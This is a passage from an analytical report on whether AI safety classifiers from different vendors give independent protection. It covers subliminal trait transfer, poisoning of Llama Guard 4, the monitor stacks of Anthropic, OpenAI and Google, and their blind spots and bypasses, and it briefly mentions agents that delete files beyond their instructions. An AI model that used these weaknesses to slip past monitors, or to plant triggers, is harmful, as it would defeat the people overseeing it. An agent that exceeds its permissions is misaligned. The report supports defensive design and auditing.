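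The same-base advantage disappeared in another of their experiments, where students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities covered animal names too, and excluding the names sharply reduced the effect in a related test, so a large part of the signal was related to the trait. A classifier maker that uses only another model's finished text or labels doesn't have these probabilities.

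Researchers also disagree about how reliably the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues saw it only when they trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of corrections of the kind NVIDIA used to make Nemotron 3.5, and not when they retrained all the student's weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the training settings more carefully and found that full retraining could also transfer the preference for cats, but needed vastly more data. With about 26,000 lists of numbers, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully retrained one 3 per cent. Adapters therefore make the transfer much easier, and classifier makers do use them.

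Nief and colleagues also object that the effect depends on giving the student familiar instructions. Wolves appeared in 50 per cent of one student's answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had no instructions. This dependence would probably not protect a safety classifier, which normally receives every prompt inside the same template used in its training.

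### A shared source of labels

Labels can also carry a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers and a judge model with a favourite animal choose between them. Training the neutral model on those choices shifted its preferences towards the judge's favourite, although each choice carried only one bit of information. Both models were copies of Qwen2.5 7B. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that traits can also pass through a judge's scores, but they detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

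Two classifiers built on the same base model, such as Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron Safety Guard, would therefore be most at risk of picking up the same hidden trait if a third model built on that base wrote or labelled training data for both. The training examples would look sound to anyone who checked them. If the classifiers had different bases, the trait would probably reach only one of them, or reach the other much more weakly.

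Ordinary labelling mistakes can spread between models that don't share a base. If a Qwen model wrongly labels a kind of harmful prompt as safe, and both makers use that label, it can mislead Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Gemma-based Nemotron 3.5 equally. So a second vendor with a different base protects better against hidden traits than against labelling mistakes. This is an inference from experiments with animal preferences, French and letter counting, because none of the subliminal learning experiments passed a blind spot for harmful prompts to a safety classifier.

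### Which supplier failures a second vendor stops

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the only experiment in this section on an actual safety classifier. It showed that corrupting 1 per cent of the data used to retrain Llama Guard 4 during an update could make it miss up to 96 per cent of harmful prompts that contained a trigger. The experiment did not include a second classifier, so the protection one would give can only be inferred.

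| Supplier failure | What a second vendor does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious insider corrupts one vendor's classifier | Stops whatever the clean classifier catches | Reasoning |
| One vendor issues a bad update | Stops whatever the other classifier catches, unless both vendors retrained on the same bad data | Experiment for the damage (Huang and colleagues), reasoning for the protection |
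| One vendor's service goes down | Keeps one layer working | Reasoning |
| One vendor silently changes its policy or model version | Limits the effect, because the other layer stays the same | Observation that versions change (Yang), reasoning for the protection |
| Public training data is contaminated | Little, if both vendors collect the same data | Experiment on single models (Souly and colleagues) and on one small pair (Karlsen and Eilertsen), reasoning for commercial products |
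| Both classifiers have a flawed base model | Little, unless fine-tuning removes the flaw from one | Experiment on survival in single models (Hu and colleagues, *MetaBackdoor*), reasoning for pairs |
| A shared labelling model passes on a hidden trait | Helps if the classifiers have different bases | Experiment on other traits (Dubiński and colleagues, Tang and colleagues), reasoning for classifiers |

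The entry for a malicious insider applies only to someone who works on the classifier. An insider at Meta who corrupted Llama 3.1 could also affect Nemotron Safety Guard without access to NVIDIA. A buyer who wants protection against insiders therefore has to count the companies behind the base models as suppliers too.

A second vendor helps during outages if the system carries on with the remaining layer when one classifier fails to respond. If the system instead blocks everything until both respond, a second vendor makes interruptions more common. Two services that are each down 0.1 per cent of the time, at unrelated times, would stop such a system about 0.2 per cent of the time.

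A second vendor gives an attacker another way to disrupt legitimate use. Huang and colleagues could make the corrupted Llama Guard 4 block up to 100 per cent of harmless prompts of a chosen kind, such as those in a particular format. If any layer can block a prompt on its own, these prompts stay blocked even when a clean classifier from another company allows them.

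## How AI companies layer safety classifiers in deployed products

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put several safety layers around their chatbots and say they build those layers from their own models, so none of the three stacks would satisfy a rule requiring different manufacturers. The companies instead vary the method, combining the main model's training to refuse with probes on its activations and separate language models that read the conversation. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also groups detection layers by how they work.

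### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked Claude's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs.

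The input and output classifiers check different texts but still had a gap in common. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless material and got the answer in disguised wording. The input classifier received only pieces that looked harmless, and the output classifier received an answer that couldn't be understood without the request. Anthropic replaced both with one "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the prompt. Hired attackers found two serious weaknesses in it in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. The single classifier therefore did at least as well as the pair, although it cost 50% more to run and guarded a different Claude model.

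The latest design in the paper guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user asks a chemistry question, the request goes through these steps:

1. While Claude writes its answer, a probe reads Claude's activations and keeps a running score of how suspicious the exchange looks.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier reads it. This happens in about 94.5 per cent of exchanges.
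3. Otherwise, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
4. The system adds the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

At the rates measured in a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, about 55,000 of every million exchanges would reach the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. The table compares this design with its predecessors. In the table, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

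| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The latest design clearly reduces the extra computing needed, which Anthropic puts at about 1 per cent. The improvement in safety is less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate, but if the two designs were equally safe, a result that good would still happen by chance about one time in nine.

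Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent published in 2025, but the improvement looks much smaller in the table. Their own version of the old design refused 0.073 per cent of requests, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the latest one. All these rates include correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused must be lower.

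Anthropic has some evidence on whether its layers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe, the Haiku-based classifier and a smaller text-reading classifier ranked the suspiciousness of about 7,000 exchanges from attackers. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text-reading classifiers' scores.

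The probe and the Haiku-based classifier come from one company and one set of training examples, and another Claude-based classifier labelled the examples for the probe. These shared origins make a poor case for implementation independence, but the difference in method seems to have mattered more, much as it did for Yang's rule layer. However, agreement in ranking differs from the error correlation φ. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average on the same attacks they used to test it, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

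### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a similar arrangement for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For example, a user might want help troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment whose results could serve either medicine or a weapon.

GPT-6 Astra may decline by itself, as OpenAI trained it to do. Meanwhile, fast "topical" classifiers check only whether the conversation concerns a monitored subject. Some use the model's activations, and others are updated versions of older OpenAI classifiers. If any classifier flags the conversation, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI describes this model as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable classifier. In higher-risk settings, another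 activation classifier can pause the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly cause concern, and may restrict or ban them. A vetted laboratory can apply for a programme that allows some of the help the monitor would normally block.

Without the monitor, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of OpenAI's most severe biology requests and wrongly refused 2.2 per cent of harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, used its own requests to test a version with safeguards. That version refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and 4.7 per cent of harmless ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2 per cent and 1 per cent respectively. Much of the gap between 99.8 and 82.9 per cent is probably due to different requests and different views of what should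 be refused.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how many harmful test cases the two-tier monitor caught when it checked prompts, when it checked answers, and overall. The table lists the misses calculated from these figures.

| Subject | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed overall | Expected overall if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
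| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes all the figures cover the same cases and that a case counts as caught if either check catches it. Under these assumptions, φ is about 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity, and the two checks are equivalent to 1.35 and 1.10 independent layers respectively. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer catches less than 1 per cent more of the cases, which is not very surprising because the same monitor performs both checks. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the miss rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

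### An attempt at independence inside one company

OpenAI tries to make some of its layers independent. It trains the main model to handle dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Littlewood and Strigini would call this separation, though here it happens within a single company. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem implies that this separation can't remove the correlation that comes from some requests being harder than others. OpenAI measured the model's refusals and the monitor's detections on different test sets, so its figures don't show how often both miss the same request.

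SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers the successor that OpenAI released in November 2026, describes a recent case of this arrangement working. In a test about evading biological screening, an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests that earlier models had refused. Every variant with the full safeguards refused the task throughout testing. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. A change to the main model had evidently weakened its own refusals without weakening the classifiers, and both layers came from OpenAI.

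The layers do less well against skilled attackers. According to the GPT-5.6 card, every round of testing by the UK AI Security Institute found attacks that got through all the safeguards on a wide range of cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. The institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block the attacks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

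### Google's probe and prompted Gemini

Google DeepMind's published design covers requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and paired them with an LLM judge, also a Gemini model.

When a prompt arrives, the probe scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so that a harmful sentence in a long document isn't averaged away. A simple probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the chosen probe missed 3 per cent. The system allows prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to the judge.

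The table shows how the probe and the judge performed separately, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known disguises missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
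| Attacks hidden in newly written stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and the judge depend on the same model, but the probe was better at recognising known disguises and the judge was better at new ones. Combining them, with the judge consulted on about 8 per cent of prompts, gave a lower overall error than using either alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as running the judge on every prompt also beat the judge, although the margins of error are wide.

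Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but their figures come from an experiment, not the deployed system. They also say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt. Google has since released newer models. *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a blog post from Future AGI, which sells AI testing tools, says that Gemini 4 Argon, generally available through Google's developer interface since October 2026, adds real-time screening.

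### Why escalation changes the value of independence

In the laboratory stacks discussed earlier, any layer could block a request. The three companies' monitors mostly work by escalation, where a first tier that uses little compute selects which exchanges go to a second tier that uses more. If the first tier lets a harmful exchange through, the second tier never checks it.

This changes the arithmetic. Suppose the first tier fails to escalate 5 per cent of harmful exchanges, and the second would miss 10 per cent if it read everything. If their misses are unrelated, a stack in which either could block would let through 0.5 per cent. An escalating system lets through every exchange that either tier misses, which is

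p₁ + p₂ − P

where P is again the share both would miss. That comes to 14.5 per cent. If the second tier's misses included all of the first's, the total would fall to 10 per cent. For given miss rates, then, an escalating system does better when its tiers miss the same cases, which is the opposite of what the NSA wants from two encryption layers.

Developers can accept this because they set the first tier to escalate far more than it needs to, which keeps p₁ small. The second tier then cuts costs and false refusals. Anthropic also keeps the probe's score in the final decision, so the probe can still help catch an exchange that the second classifier would have cleared.

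Independence still helps between the main model's refusals and the monitor, since either can stop a harmful answer. It also helps among the topical classifiers in OpenAI's first tier, since any one of them can escalate. A developer who bought a second tier from another company would satisfy a two-vendor rule, but that tier couldn't catch anything the first had missed unless it read all the traffic itself.

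### The case for keeping every layer in-house

Access to a model's activations is the best reason for building layers in-house. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that a detector could reuse the main model's internal computations and add only as much computation as one of the model's many layers. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25 per cent to the computation. An outside company could build such a detector only if the developer let it work with the model's internals. OpenAI also has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model, which ties them closely to its release schedule.

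But this argument applies only to the layers that read activations. Anthropic's second classifier and Google's judge read text, which a classifier from any company could also do.

Speed is a weaker reason. A classifier that can stop an answer midway has to keep up with the model, and sending every piece of text to another company's servers would add delay. But the developer could run the outside company's classifier on its own machines, as buyers of NVIDIA's packaged classifiers can. If the outside classifier served only as a second tier like Anthropic's, it would read about one in 18 exchanges.

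Developers also hold dangerous information they don't want to spread. OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private because publishing them could help an attacker. But it has shared them with selected outside experts for feedback, and it gave the UK AI Security Institute the exact wording of its monitoring policy. If OpenAI can trust outsiders with this material for testing, it could presumably trust a carefully chosen supplier. Still, the material could then leak from the supplier too, and an outside classifier might also need access to users' private conversations.

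The remaining reason is that a single company can apply one policy throughout. OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on who the user is. In one test of creating proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks with standard access and 92 per cent with the access given to vetted defenders. Without the user's status, an outside layer would probably block much of this approved work. Keeping the policy consistent makes an outside layer harder to run but still possible, because the developer could pass on the user's status and its written policy, and some classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard, can apply a policy that the buyer supplies.

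The main reason to add a classifier from another company is that a company's own models might share flaws. Anthropic's main model, probe and second classifier all depend on Claude models, so a backdoor in the company's training data could affect all three. An outside classifier would help if its maker had not collected the same data. For ordinary misses, the evidence suggests that adding a layer that works differently helps more than adding one from a different company.

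A developer could get part of the benefit at lower cost by running an outside classifier on a random sample of the exchanges its own first tier had cleared. This could reveal kinds of harmful request that the first tier regularly misses, though it would come too late to block them. People would have to check the flagged exchanges, since nearly all flags would be false alarms in most traffic.

### Customers who add another company's filter

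Companies that build products on these models can combine vendors even if the developers don't. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service has a function called ApplyGuardrail that checks text without running a model, so customers can use Amazon's filters around another company's model, including one that Amazon doesn't host. Microsoft applies its own content filters to prompts and answers when customers use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. A business that uses either arrangement has a model trained by one company behind classifiers from another, and could claim manufacturer diversity.

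The filters may cover different dangers, though. The core categories in Microsoft's service are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, while OpenAI's two-tier monitor screens for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity content. For a request about a pathogen, the customer may have only OpenAI's layers unless it adds a rule for that subject. Amazon's service, for example, lets customers describe topics to deny. Counting vendors would hide this gap, because two filters can cover different subjects, leaving each subject covered by only one of them.

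A customer can also add a layer that largely duplicates one the developer already runs. For example, putting gpt-oss-safeguard around GPT-6 Astra would add a classifier similar to OpenAI's own second tier, the safety reasoner. The added classifier would read every conversation, including those that OpenAI's topical classifiers had not escalated, and it could apply the customer's own policy. But requests that get past the safety reasoner might well get past gpt-oss-safeguard too.

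An extra layer may be most useful where the developer's own monitoring has gaps. OpenAI runs a separate monitor to detect agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by deleting files without permission. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. It doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra in one of OpenAI's older developer interfaces. For some requests in a newer interface, it can send an alert but can't pause the agent. A customer could fill these gaps with a rule layer, like the one Yang tested, that checks each command before it runs.

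Adding a second company's guard may help little where the developer's layers already cover a danger. In Karne's tests, adding one to the best guard did little better than loosening the best guard's threshold, though Karne did not test Amazon's or Microsoft's filters.

Customers also find it hard to measure joint misses. OpenAI told its outside testers which stage of the stack had blocked each attempt, but ordinary users don't get this information. A customer can compare its own filter with OpenAI's stack as a whole, but can't easily tell whether the filter duplicates the main model's refusals or the monitor.

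### What laws and commitments ask for

The main rules on AI safeguards leave the choice of layers to the developer. The European Union's AI Act allows high-risk systems to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not require redundancy or set a test of whether the redundant parts are independent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law requires a developer to use safety classifiers from two companies or to show how often its layers fail together.

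Companies base their voluntary commitments on how dangerous a model is. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the core components of these commitments as identifying capabilities that could pose severe risks, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing mitigations. A developer can do all of this using only its own layers. OpenAI trains its refusals and classifiers separately, which is closer to the NSA's idea of independence, but it presents this as a design choice, not a requirement.

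Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor examines a company's controls periodically and does not decide whether to block a particular request, so the agreement resembles CSfC's laboratory evaluations rather than its two-vendor rule. Auditors could still look for shared weaknesses by asking developers how many harmful test cases every layer missed. A company can provide that number without buying anything from a rival.
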